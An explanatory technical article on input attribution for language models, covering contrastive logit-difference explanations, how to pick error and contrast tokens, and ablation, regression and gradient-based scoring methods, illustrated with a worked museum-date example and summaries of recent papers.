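# Using input attribution to locate and correct errors in language model answers

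## What it means to trace a wrong answer to the input

Input attribution is a set of techniques for finding which parts of a language model's input led it to a particular output. Each part gets a score, which is high if the part did a lot to push the model towards that output and near zero if it made little difference. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) frame attribution as the question of how the output changes when a piece of the prompt is removed. The answers help people to credit sources, cut useless material from long prompts and catch some kinds of text that an attacker has planted. They can also help people find what caused a wrong answer and then fix it.

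### How a language model writes an answer

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To write an answer, it takes the whole sequence of tokens so far, computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next, picks one, adds it to the end and starts again. The sequence begins with whatever the user and the application supply: instructions, a question, often some documents or search results. After that it grows with the model's own words. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, write the probability of the i-th token of a response as

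p(rᵢ | c₁, …, q₁, …, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

where the c's are the tokens of the supplied context, the q's those of the question, and the r's those the model has already written. The last group matters for debugging, because a wrong word early in an answer becomes part of the input for everything after it. Some models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning joins the input too. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, score the sentences of such reasoning in the same way as the sentences of a document.

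An invented example will make the rest easier to follow. A prompt contains three sentences:

- Sentence A: "The museum opened in 1962."
- Sentence B: "Its new wing opened in 1987."
- Sentence C: "The café closes at five."

The user asks when the museum opened, and the model answers, "The museum opened in 1987."

Suppose that each year is a single token (real models often split numbers into pieces). The mistake then happens at one point, just after the model has written "The museum opened in". At that point the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The logit is the product of two lists of numbers: the model's final internal state at that position, and a list that belongs to the candidate token. A standard function then turns all the logits into probabilities. Under that function, the ratio between the probabilities of two tokens depends only on the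 difference between their logits:

P("1987") / P("1962") = e^(logit of "1987" − logit of "1962")

If the two logits are 9 and 7, the difference is 2, and the model gives "1987" about 7.4 times the probability of "1962".

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, explain the difference between the two tokens' logits instead of the wrong token's logit alone. Much of what raises the logit of "1987" also raises that of "1962", such as the fact that a year should come next. Subtracting the logit of "1962" from that of "1987" removes these shared influences and leaves the reason for choosing one year over the other. In the paper's terms, "1987" is the error token, the first token at which the answer goes wrong, and "1962" is the contrast token. The logit difference is positive as long as the model prefers the error token.

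An attribution method divides the input into sources, which may be single tokens, sentences or whole documents, and gives each source a score. When the method is used to explain the logit difference, a positive score means the source pushed the model towards "1987", and a negative score means it pushed towards "1962". Sentence B should get a positive score, sentence A a negative one, and the café a score close to zero. Some methods compute these scores by removing sources and running the model again, and others by working backwards through the model's calculations.

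*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) discusses input attribution alongside two other kinds of attribution. Training data attribution looks for the training examples that shaped an output. To test their method for doing this, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, planted harmful and false examples in the data for three models and checked whether the method could find them. Component attribution looks for the parts of the model that produced an output. For example, *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) reports a search for the attention heads and layers behind a model's citations. The practical appeal of input attribution is that nearly all users can edit a prompt, while most cannot retrain a model or change its internals.

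### Influence is not support

Sentence B plausibly caused the model to write "1987", but it doesn't support the claim that the museum opened that year. Much confusion about citations comes from mixing up what caused a claim with what supports it.

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) named the two relations in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. Corroborative attribution finds sources that support a statement, and contributive attribution finds sources that influenced the model to make it. Their contributive sources were training documents. Cohen-Wang and colleagues later applied "contributive attribution" to the text in a prompt, which is the sense relevant to input attribution.

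Support and influence call for different tests. To check support, one reads the source and the claim and asks whether the claim repeats, paraphrases or follows from the source. It doesn't matter which model wrote the claim. To check influence, one needs the model that wrote it. A second model might read the same three sentences and also answer "1987" because of a muddled web page in its training data. Sentence B would support that answer as little as before, and would have no influence on it.

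Influence is usually more useful than support for tracing an error. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that when a model misreads a fact, a search for supporting sources may find nothing, since no source supports the false claim. A search for influential sources should find the fact that the model misread.

A document can support an answer without having influenced it, which is harder to spot because nothing looks wrong. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that names Berlin as the capital of Germany and cites a document that confirms it. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have learned the answer in training and attached a document that happened to match, which they call post-rationalization. The text is identical either way. They therefore call a citation faithful only if the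 document was in the context, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were not faithful.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and a better control. They let the model answer a question from five passages, copied four words of its answer into a passage it had not cited, and ran it again. In one case the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker, citing an article on Ledger. After the change it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, though the Ledger article was still there. Citations moved to the altered passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on web pages. These results show that citations can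 follow surface wording, but the evidence is somewhat indirect because Khan and Bhuyan did not remove passages to see whether the answer depended on them.

In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) took a question about whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, removed the retrieved documents one at a time, and regenerated the answer each time. One of the documents the model had cited had only weak influence, while seven it had not cited changed the output. This is a single example, and "output" here includes the wording and citations as well as the verdict, so it is little evidence of how common the mismatch is. It is still a good reason not to assume that a model's own citations show what caused an error.

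### Where the cause can lie

Wrong answers that look alike can have quite different causes, and it helps to sort them by where the cause lies.

Sometimes the input misleads the model, most obviously when the prompt contains a false statement. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes experiments that kept a question and a wrong answer fixed and varied which source endorsed the answer. Models followed the false claim whether it came from the user, a third party or a reference work. More credible sources influenced them more, and a result that appeared to come from a lookup tool was especially persuasive. True statements can also mislead a model, as Sentence B does by putting a second opening date next to the first.

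In other cases the right information is in the prompt, but the model gives it too little weight. Tan and colleagues describe a user who asked for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without commas. A small model, Qwen3-0.6B, began "In the land of thy golden halls" and then wrote a comma. The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted strongly against that choice, as it did in the larger Qwen3-4B, but in the small model it did not.

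These two causes often occur together. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) gave models a fact sheet that named a footballer's old club, along with his current Wikipedia page, which named the new one. When a model still answered with the old club, the page had raised the new club's score inside the model but had lowered the old club's score far less than in the successful cases. The researchers measured these scores without intervening on them, so the result describes the failure but does not prove its mechanism. The museum answer follows the same pattern, with sentence B influencing the answer too much and sentence A too little.

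A third possibility is that the knowledge is missing. Walters and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, about facts that had changed after its training ended. Without search, it got 24 of 103 questions right. If the museum prompt contained only the sentence about the café, the model would have to answer from its training or guess, and no sentence in the prompt would be the cause of a wrong answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues likewise say that a good method should attribute an answer that comes from training to no source.

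It can be hard to tell from a wrong answer whether the model lacked the information or neglected it in the input. Asked in August 2026 whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, Luna ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and said yes, though Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. Luna cited an outdated article, but we can't tell from the search log alone whether the answer came from that article or from training. One way to find out is to supply the evidence. On a set of 50 claims about sport, a model called gemma-4-31b endorsed the outdated claim 14 times when it had to find the right page among search results, and never when Walters and colleagues put that page in the prompt. For the smaller qwen3-8b, the count only fell from 16 of 49 to 8 of 49. Missing information can't explain those last eight errors, because the page was in the prompt.

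Finally, the model may have all the information it needs but make a mistake in working out the answer. In one of Tan and colleagues' mathematics cases, Qwen3-0.6B had to compute 1.0175 to the power of 20, which is about 1.415. It wrote "1.4" and then ranked "0" above "1" as the next digit. Neither the scores for the input tokens nor a coarse trace through the model's layers explained why. A similar error could occur in the museum example if the question were how many years passed between the two openings. If the model answers 24 instead of 25, both dates will probably have a large influence on the answer, and both are correct.

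Attribution scores can point to an obvious cause in the prompt only when the model was misled by an input or neglected one. A misleading source should have a large positive score. A neglected source is harder to spot because its score is near zero when it should be strongly negative. A person has to judge which source should have mattered, because the scores don't indicate it. If the error comes from missing knowledge, there is nothing in the prompt to find. If it comes from a faulty computation, the high scores may fall on good sources, and deleting them will make the answer worse.

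### What counts as a repair

Suppose that someone deletes sentence B and runs the model again. Three different results could pass for success.

The weakest is a token flip, in which "1987" is no longer the model's first choice. The answer can still be wrong after a flip, for example if the model now writes "The museum opened in 1975". Tan and colleagues report that masking about two high-scoring tokens, on average, was enough to stop a model from choosing its error token. This figure counts token flips and doesn't show what the model chose instead.

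A stronger result is that the model produces the right token, "1962". The text that follows can still contain an error. For example, "The museum opened in 1962, together with its new wing" gives the right year but wrongly says that the wing opened at the same time.

Answer recovery means that the complete answer is correct, which is the result a user cares about. A model can recover the answer without producing the contrast token at the position where the error occurred. For example, a model that writes a new answer from a changed prompt might begin "Visitors first came in 1962", and then that position no longer exists. A success rate for one of these results therefore does not measure success on another.

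The whole procedure runs as follows:

1. Find the error token in the wrong answer and choose a contrast token.
2. Compute a score for each source in the input, usually for the logit difference between the two tokens.
3. Remove or mask the high-scoring sources and check that the model's preference really changes.
4. Read the scores for the likely cause: a misleading source, a neglected one, or neither.
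5. Repair the answer by changing the input and generating again, by steering the model while it writes, or by revising the text it has written.
6. Check the complete answer, including the parts that were right before the repair.

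## Choosing the wrong token and the right alternative

An attribution method explains a number that the model computes, such as a logit or a probability, so someone has to choose that number before computing any scores. In the museum example, one could explain why "1987" had a high logit, why it had a higher logit than "1962", or why the whole sentence was likely. Each prompt sentence's score can correctly differ depending on which number is chosen, because each number depends on sentences A, B and C differently. The difference in logit between the wrong token and a better one is often the most useful number for tracing an error.

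### Why this token and not that one?

In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) introduced this kind of question for language models, taking the idea of contrastive explanation from a 1990 article by the philosopher Peter Lipton. Their example is the unfinished sentence "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 completed with "barking". A standard attribution method gave most of the credit to "from", the word just before the prediction. "From" calls for a verb ending in "-ing", which helps explain the form of the prediction but not why GPT-2 chose "barking" over "crying" or "walking". When Yin and Neubig asked why the model chose "barking" instead of "crying", the credit went to "dog", and when they replaced "crying" with "walking" in the question, it went to "stop".

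Choosing a word involves many decisions, such as its part of speech, tense and meaning. An explanation of that word alone mixes the evidence for all of them. Comparing two words that differ in only one respect isolates the evidence for that decision.

As a formula, the logit difference that Tan and colleagues explain is:

Δℓ = ℓ(error token) − ℓ(contrast token) = h · (w_error − w_contrast)

Here h is the model's final internal state and each w is a token's own list of numbers, so anything in h that raises both logits equally drops out. To see what this does to the scores, suppose that each logit in the museum example were a simple sum of contributions:

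| Source | Adds to "1987" | Adds to "1962" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer so far ("The museum opened in") | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Sentence A (museum, 1962) | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Sentence B (wing, 1987) | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Sentence C (café) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 7 | 2 |

Explaining the logit of "1987" alone would give the top score to the answer's own words. It would also give sentence A a positive score, as if the correct fact had helped cause the mistake, when sentence A only made years in general more likely. The subtraction in the last column avoids both problems. Real models don't add up this neatly, but the subtraction serves the same purpose.

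The subtraction also gives the same result whether it uses logits or log-probabilities. A token's log-probability is its logit minus a term that depends on the whole vocabulary. That term is the same for both tokens, so it cancels.

Yin and Neubig tested whether contrastive explanations find the right evidence, using sentences in which grammar settles the choice between two words. After "Many teenagers were helping", for example, the next word can be "themselves" but not "herself", because of the word "teenagers". They measured how well each explanation picked out the deciding word, for GPT-2 and a similar model, GPT-Neo. Across 12 kinds of sentence, contrastive explanations generally did better than plain ones, which did not always beat random scores. For most methods, the advantage grew with the distance between the deciding word and the predicted word. That is encouraging for long prompts,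 although the test used only short sentences.

Contrastive explanations helped human readers modestly. Ten graduate students in machine learning guessed which of two words GPT-2 had chosen. They were right 61.4% of the time without any explanation, 63.1% and 64.0% with two kinds of non-contrastive explanation, and 64.6% and 65.6% with the contrastive versions. When GPT-2's choice was wrong, they were right only 52.25% of the time even with contrastive explanations, little better than chance. Debugging an answer is easier in one respect, because the person doing it already knows which word the model chose.

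### Finding the first wrong token

Yin and Neubig's grammar test came with the right and wrong words already marked. A real wrong answer may run to hundreds of tokens, and an analyst must find both the wrong token and the right alternative. Tan and colleagues developed a procedure for finding them and applied it to 926 failures on four benchmarks. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions such as "use no commas", MATH contains mathematics problems, and EvalPlus contains programming tasks. In GAIA2, the model acts as an agent that operates simulated apps, such as a calendar or a file system. The failures came from Qwen3-4B on GAIA2 and from the smaller Qwen3-0.6B on the rest. Both models always output their highest-ranked token, so the error token was the one the model had ranked first.

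To find the error token, Tan and colleagues gave each failed answer, with its tokens numbered, to four large models: GPT-5.2, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2-Thinking. Each model had to name the first wrong token, give its number and briefly explain the choice. Under the instructions, breaking a formatting rule counted as an error in the final answer but not in the reasoning before it. On GAIA2, the models had to look for the first token that committed the agent to a course that could not fulfil the request, such as the start of the wrong tool's name. Earlier speculation about using that tool did not count.

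If at least two of the four models agreed, human annotators checked the result and corrected it where necessary. At least two models chose exactly the same token in 74.3% of cases on IFEval, 57.4% on EvalPlus and 56.0% on MATH. Counting choices up to three tokens apart as agreement raises these figures to 89.2%, 86.7% and 88.0%. Agreement by chance would be between 1.2% and 7.7%. The annotators approved 86% to 97% of the choices that met the looser criterion. Tan and colleagues don't give these figures for GAIA2, where the inputs average more than 12,000 tokens and the first error may be hardest to find.

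The looser test is good evidence that the models found roughly the right place, but attribution needs the exact token. In the museum answer, the token three places before "1987" is "museum". The answer has not yet gone wrong at that point, and "museum" has no sensible contrast token. The human check is therefore essential.

In some answers, it is debatable exactly where the error begins. One EvalPlus task was to return the even digits between two numbers, a and b, which could come in either order. Qwen3-0.6B began its loop with "range(a", which goes wrong if a is the larger number. Tan and colleagues took "(a" as the error token and "(min" as the contrast token, since "range(min(a, b)" would start from the smaller number. But a program that begins with "range(a" can still be correct if a condition later in the same line handles the reverse order, so deciding where this error begins requires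 judging how the model was going to continue.

### Finding a contrast token

With the error token in hand, Tan and colleagues looked for an alternative in the following order:

1. They went through the ten tokens that the failing model ranked highest at that position, and took the highest-ranked one that would lead to a better continuation.
2. If there was none, they did the same with the top ten of a larger model from the same family. This was Qwen3-1.7B for Qwen3-0.6B, and Qwen3-8B for Qwen3-4B.
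3. If that failed too, they chose a suitable token by hand.

They also required the contrast token to correct the answer. In the museum example, one would replace "1987" with "1962", let the model continue, and check whether the result was correct. The paper's main text says that the token must recover a correct answer, but the appendix says that the token should plausibly lead to a more correct one. Only the main text's stricter requirement establishes that the error depended on that token.

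Finally, they kept a pair only if the logit difference was greater than 1. At a difference of 1, the model gives the error token about 2.7 times the probability of the contrast token, so the threshold excludes cases where the model was nearly undecided. It also guards against rounding errors, since running the same model at a different numerical precision can shift logits by up to about 0.5.

Most failures did not pass every stage. The table shows the share that dropped out at each stage, the share that should remain, and the share of usable pairs that Tan and colleagues report.

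| | IFEval | GAIA2 | MATH | EvalPlus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model never stopped writing | 17.3% | 12% | 6.7% | 0% |
| No identifiable error token | 0% | 5% | 6.7% | 43.3% |
| No suitable contrast token | 67.3% | 68% | 37.7% | 36.8% |
| Logit difference too small | 1.9% | 0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| Remaining, by subtraction | 13.5% | 15% | 35.6% | 19.9% |
| Usable pairs, as reported | 20.8% | 17.0% | 40.7% | 19.6% |

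The last two rows should match but don't. The number of usable cases is also uncertain. The reported rates imply about 55 on IFEval, 37 on MATH and 53 on EvalPlus, but only 21, 17 and 19 are listed in an appendix that is said to include them all. The rates are best read as approximate, with about a fifth of failures giving a usable pair on three of the benchmarks and about two fifths on MATH.

On IFEval, GAIA2 and MATH, most lost cases had no suitable contrast token. On EvalPlus, the largest loss came earlier, in the search for the error token. This is hard to reconcile with the 86.7% agreement within three tokens, but it fits the difficulty of identifying where a faulty program first goes wrong.

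The filter keeps a failure only if changing one token is enough to correct the answer, so it removes answers that go wrong gradually and answers that the model is too weak to finish correctly even from a good start. The causes that attribution finds for the remaining failures may not explain the ones removed. Tan and colleagues suggest comparing whole phrases or reasoning steps to handle errors that build up, but leave this to future work.

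They tested whether a looser choice of contrast token would change the explanations. For each of 12 randomly chosen failures, they built three more pairs with different contrast tokens. On average, 7.51 of the ten tokens that pushed hardest towards the error were the same as with the original pair. The sample is small, and the comparison leaves out tokens with negative scores, where a neglected instruction such as "no commas" should appear. Still, the result is reassuring for someone who can't easily choose between several reasonable alternatives. It is compatible with the "barking" example, where changing the alternative changed the explanation completely, because "crying" and "walking" differ from "barking" in different ways, while several ways of avoiding the same mistake tend to have more in common.

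The pair can also change with how the model is run. Most of these tests used Qwen3-0.6B with its reasoning mode off. When Tan and colleagues turned it on for 21 IFEval cases, the pair changed in 4 because the model reached its answer differently.

### The attribution contract

After choosing the two tokens, the analyst must also decide whether to score the model's own earlier words, which are part of its input, along with the prompt. Tan and colleagues score both.

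Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract*, argues that many apparent disagreements between attribution methods come from leaving such decisions unstated. An attribution contract is a statement of five things:

- the model score to explain, such as a logit or a log-probability
- what to hold fixed
- the output to explain, such as one token or a whole response
- the process by which the model generates text
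- the features, or sources, that may receive credit

How a model generates text matters because not all models write from left to right. Diffusion language models fill in or refine a text over several rounds, so they have no single "next token" to explain. For ordinary language models, the choices that most often cause confusion are which output to explain, which sources to consider and what to hold fixed.

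Nguyen illustrates this by applying the same attribution method throughout to a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If we explain "noir" and allow every earlier token to receive credit, most of the credit goes to "Le chien est", because those words do a lot to predict what comes next. If we hold "Le chien est" fixed and allow only the prompt to receive credit, the credit goes mainly to "black". The model still reads the three French words, but they receive no score. If we explain the whole French sentence instead, the scores describe how the prompt influenced all four words, not just "noir".

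Mixing up these questions can lead someone to look for the cause of an error in the wrong place. In Nguyen's example, a model summarises a document and mentions something that the document doesn't contain. A practitioner computes scores for everything that came before the invented item. The words of the summary just before it get most of the credit, and the document gets little. These scores alone don't show that the document had nothing to do with the mistake, or that the model made the item up from its own earlier words.

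Nguyen calls this the self-attribution fallacy, which means treating credit given to the model's own earlier words as evidence of how the prompt influenced the answer. The scores may be good evidence of what helped predict the next token, but the model generated those earlier words with the document in its context, and the document may have led to them. To find which parts of the document explain the invented item, the practitioner should hold the summary up to that point fixed and attribute the probability of the complete item to the document's tokens only.

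This is a better question, but its answer can also mislead. Some word in the document will always rank first, even if the model drew the invented item entirely from its training. The practitioner therefore has to check both the ranking and whether removing the top-ranked words makes much difference.

A contrast token also helps. "Le chien est" probably supports "blanc" (white) about as well as it supports "noir", so explaining the difference between the two should remove most of the credit for those words. A contrast token helps much less when the model's earlier words favour the error. Suppose the museum answer had continued, "The museum opened in 1987 and turned thirty in 2017." If we choose "2017" as the error token and "1992" as the contrast token, nearly all the credit will go to "1987", which the model wrote. Sentence B, the source of the original error, may get almost none. Holding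 the model's earlier words fixed wouldn't solve this, because "1987" would still determine the answer. Explaining the first error token, "1987", avoids the problem because no wrong word comes before it.

Another option is to trace the influence back through the model's own words. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) criticises methods that add up only the prompt's direct influence on each generated token, because they miss influence that passes through earlier words of the answer. The paper proposes a graph that links prompt and generated tokens to the tokens they influenced, and it adds up influence along the graph's paths. In the museum example, such a graph should lead from "2017" back to "1987" and then to sentence B. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) applies a similar method to models that read images as well as text.

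### One token, a span or the whole answer

Explaining a single token works best when the error begins in one place and has a clear alternative, as in the museum answer. A single token is also the easiest target to check, since one can change the input and see how the two logits change. But many errors can't be reduced to one token.

A span is more suitable for an invented name, a wrong phrase or a made-up file path. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), which presents a method for scoring input tokens, extends it to spans by using their joint log-probability:

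log P(span) = Σ log P(each token in the span | everything before it)

The computation required grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens in the span, but some tokens will be less informative than others. Once a model has written the first half of an invented surname, the second half may be nearly certain, so attributing it to the prompt reveals little. Contrasts are also harder to set up for phrases. One can subtract the joint log-probability of a correct phrase from that of the wrong one, but if the two differ in length, the longer one will usually be less likely simply because it has more tokens.

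One can also explain the whole answer. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) scores each prompt token by how the probability of the complete response changes when the information from that token is missing. This suits broad questions, such as which of several documents shaped a reply, and replies that are wrong throughout. It is less useful when a long answer contains one wrong year, because the score reflects every word of the answer, and the prompt tokens that influenced the year may be hard to distinguish from those that influenced the rest.

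For both spans and whole answers, Nguyen recommends testing the scores by changing the prompt and recomputing the probability of the original text, without generating a new answer, which would test something else. The recomputed probability can show that a source supported the wrong answer, but the model may still not give the right answer without that source.

When a model reasons before it answers, explaining the final answer that the user sees may reveal little about how the model reached it. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, found that in four small models the reasoning usually states the answer before the model formally gives it, so the model only has to repeat it. The average loss on the answer tokens, which measures how hard they were to predict, was so low that it corresponds to a probability of at least 99.6%. The loss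 rose sharply when Mishra removed the reasoning from the context.

Mishra scored attention heads, not parts of the input, to decide which heads to remove when shrinking the model. In the two smallest models, choosing heads by their effect on the final answer gave accuracy 27.6 and 32.2 percentage points lower than choosing them by their effect on the reasoning. The results for the two larger models were inconclusive. Input attribution will probably have the same problem, because the prompt has very little direct effect on a final answer that merely repeats the reasoning. The better target for attribution is the step where the reasoning first went wrong.

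## Computing attribution scores

Once the error token and contrast token have been chosen, the next step is to divide the difference between their logits among the parts of the input. Some methods remove parts of the input and run the model again. Others run the model once, then either work backwards through its calculations or reuse its attention weights. The methods need different kinds of access to the model, and some need hundreds of times as much computation as others.

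Computation is usually measured in forward passes, where one forward pass is one run of the model over a piece of text. A single pass gives the probability of every token in an existing text, such as a wrong answer. Writing a new answer takes much longer, because the model has to produce the tokens one after another.

### Removing one source at a time

The simplest kind of ablation is leave-one-out. One computes the logit difference with the whole input, deletes one source, computes the difference again, and takes the change as that source's score:

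score(i) = Δℓ(whole input) − Δℓ(input without source i)

In the museum example, the question and the words "The museum opened in" stay in place throughout, and only the three sentences come and go. Suppose the model gives these results:

| Input | Logit difference ("1987" − "1962") | Score of the missing sentence |
|---|---|---|
| All three sentences | 2.0 | |
| Without A (museum, 1962) | 3.0 | 2.0 − 3.0 = −1.0 |
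| Without B (wing, 1987) | −1.5 | 2.0 − (−1.5) = 3.5 |
| Without C (café) | 1.9 | 2.0 − 1.9 = 0.1 |

Sentence B has by far the highest score. Without it, the model gives "1962" about 4.5 times the probability of "1987". This is a token flip because "1987" can no longer be the model's first choice, although a third year might now rank above both. Sentence A has a negative score because removing it strengthens the model's preference for "1987".

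The three scores add up to 2.6 instead of 2.0, and the scores for sentences A and B differ from the −0.5 and 2.5 in the earlier table of simple sums. This is because deleting a sentence from a prompt also changes how the model processes the rest. Without sentence A, for example, the "Its" in "Its new wing" has no museum to refer to.

Leave-one-out takes one forward pass for each source, plus one for the whole input, so the museum prompt takes four passes. Scoring every token of an average GAIA2 input from Tan and colleagues would take more than 12,000 passes, each over a long text. Scoring whole sentences or documents instead takes fewer passes.

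The method requires the probabilities that the model gives to particular tokens, but not access to the model's internals. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* points out that these probabilities are easy to get when people run a model themselves, but harder to get through a chatbot or a company's interface. Someone who can only send and receive text has to delete the source, generate several new answers, and count how often the mistake comes back.

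Deleting a source that is a full sentence usually leaves readable text, but deleting a single word may break the grammar, and the model may then react to that as well as to the missing information. The alternatives are to replace the source with a placeholder, or to keep the text intact and block the model from attending to the source.

*Probabilistic Attribution* takes a more elaborate approach, which treats the token as unknown:

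score = log [ P(response | prompt) / P(response | prompt with this token unknown) ]

To get the lower probability, the method averages over every token that could stand in that position, weighting each by how well it fits the rest of the prompt. For "1987" in sentence B, most of the weight would presumably go to other years. The score would then measure what this particular year contributes compared with a typical one, and the sentence would stay grammatical. The drawback is that computing the average directly takes a run for every token in the vocabulary, about 50,000 for GPT-2, at each position in the prompt. The experiments covered seven prompts of a few sentences each and eight models with at most 1.7 billion parameters.

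### Removing many sources at random

ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed for scoring sentences in a context, removes many sources at once. It works as follows:

1. Pick a random subset of the sources, keeping each with a probability of one half.
2. Delete the rest and compute p, the probability that the model gives to the original response.
3. Convert p to log(p / (1 − p)).
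4. Repeat this a few dozen times or more, with a new random subset each time.
5. Fit a linear formula that predicts the converted probability from which sources were present:

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Each v is 1 if its source was present and 0 otherwise, and b is a constant. The weight w of a source is its attribution score.

The conversion in step 3 makes the fit easier because the converted probability can take any value, as a sum of weights can, while a probability must stay between 0 and 1. For a single token with only one likely alternative, the converted probability is also almost equal to the logit difference. If "1962" is the only likely alternative to "1987", then p / (1 − p) is almost exactly the probability of "1987" divided by that of "1962", and the logarithm of that ratio is the logit difference. When there are several likely alternatives, one can fit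 the same formula to the logit difference directly.

In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. They computed the scores from only 32 random ablations. Normally, 32 measurements can't determine 98 weights. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used a form of regression called LASSO, which minimises

(average squared error) + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

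The second term penalizes every non-zero weight, so the fit sets most weights to zero and keeps those that explain the results best. This works if only a few sources matter. In experiments that counted a source as relevant if removing it changed the probability of the statement by a factor of two or more, even long contexts typically had only a handful of relevant sources. The Antarctica example had two, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

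ContextCite needs the same access as leave-one-out. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used between 32 and 256 ablations, so it takes less compute than leave-one-out when there are more sources than ablations. The same runs can also be used to compute scores for every statement in the answer, since each forward pass gives the probabilities of all the answer's tokens.

Random removal also handles overlapping sources better than leave-one-out does. Suppose the museum prompt includes a photo caption that repeats the date of the new wing, and that either the caption or sentence B is enough to cause the mistake. Leave-one-out gives both scores near zero, because deleting one leaves the other in place. With random subsets, the caption is missing half the time, and in those runs sentence B makes its full difference of, say, 3.5. Averaged over all runs, its effect is 1.75, and so is the caption's. A linear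 fit would find these averages as its weights, apart from some shrinkage by LASSO.

But the two weights would be the same if the mistake occurred only when sentence B and the caption were both present. Each source would again make a difference of 3.5 half the time and no difference otherwise, so each weight would again be 1.75. Deleting one source would then fix the mistake, whereas both have to be deleted when either is enough to cause it. Leave-one-out can distinguish these cases, because it gives scores near 0 when either source is enough and 3.5 when both are necessary. After running ContextCite, it is therefore worth deleting the top sources one at a time, and then together.

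### Gradients

Ablation gets expensive when there are thousands of tokens to score. Gradient methods score them all together by using the model's own arithmetic.

A model turns each input token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and computes everything else from those numbers. The gradient of the logit difference is the set of rates at which that difference changes as each number in the embedding changes slightly, with the others held fixed. Standard machine-learning software computes all these rates in one backward pass, which goes through the model's calculations in reverse after a forward pass.

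Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, compare two simple ways of turning the rates into one score per token. With x for the embedding of token t and ∇ for its gradient, they are:

- gradient norm: score(t) = ‖∇‖, for instance the sum of the absolute values in ∇
- gradient × input: score(t) = ∇ · x, the sum of each number in x times its gradient

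A gradient norm measures how sensitive the model is to a token, but it can't be negative. In the museum example, sentences A and B could both get high scores even though they push in opposite directions. A contrastive explanation also requires subtracting the logits before computing the norm, because computing a norm for each logit and then subtracting gives a different and less meaningful number.

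Gradient × input does give signed scores, and the scores for tokens can be added up to score a sentence. These scores would be exact if the logit difference were proportional to the numbers in the embeddings. In a real model it isn't, and this can cause serious errors. Suppose the output depends on a single number x. As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises steadily from 0 to 1, and after that it stays at 1. If x is 3, a slight change has no effect, so the gradient is 0 and both methods give a score of 0, even though setting x to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

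Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, deals with this by following the gradient along a path. The path is a straight line from a baseline x′, which stands for an input without information, to the actual input x:

score(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

f is the output to explain, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The integral is the average gradient along the path. In the example above, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest. The average is 1/3, and multiplying it by 3 gives a score of 1, the whole output. In general, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

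In practice, one averages the gradient at a number of points along the path. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the method's developers found 20 to 300 points enough to approximate the integral to within 5%. Each point requires its own backward pass, so the method can take as much compute as ContextCite.

Choosing a baseline is a bigger problem than the amount of computation. *Axiomatic Attribution* suggests a black image for image models and an embedding of all zeros for text. But no word has an embedding of zeros, so most inputs along the path are unlike any the model was trained on. Arras and colleagues left integrated gradients out of their comparison partly for this reason. The baseline can change the scores a great deal, and there is no good way to choose one without known correct scores to compare against.

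For debugging a particular answer, a baseline made of real text may be more useful. For example, the baseline could be the museum prompt with "1987" in sentence B replaced by "1990", provided both prompts have the same number of tokens. The formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which is zero wherever the two prompts match, so only the replaced year would receive any attribution. This method therefore only works for testing a source that one already suspects.

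All gradient methods need the model's weights and enough memory to store its intermediate calculations for the backward pass. They normally can't be used through a company's text interface. They can be run with an open model on one's own hardware, although memory can run out on long inputs.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also works backwards, but it divides up the output instead of measuring how fast the output would change. It starts with the number to explain, such as a logit difference of 2, and works back one layer at a time, splitting each unit's share, called its relevance, among the units that fed into it. The total stays the same from layer to layer, apart from small losses, and the relevance that reaches each input token is its score.

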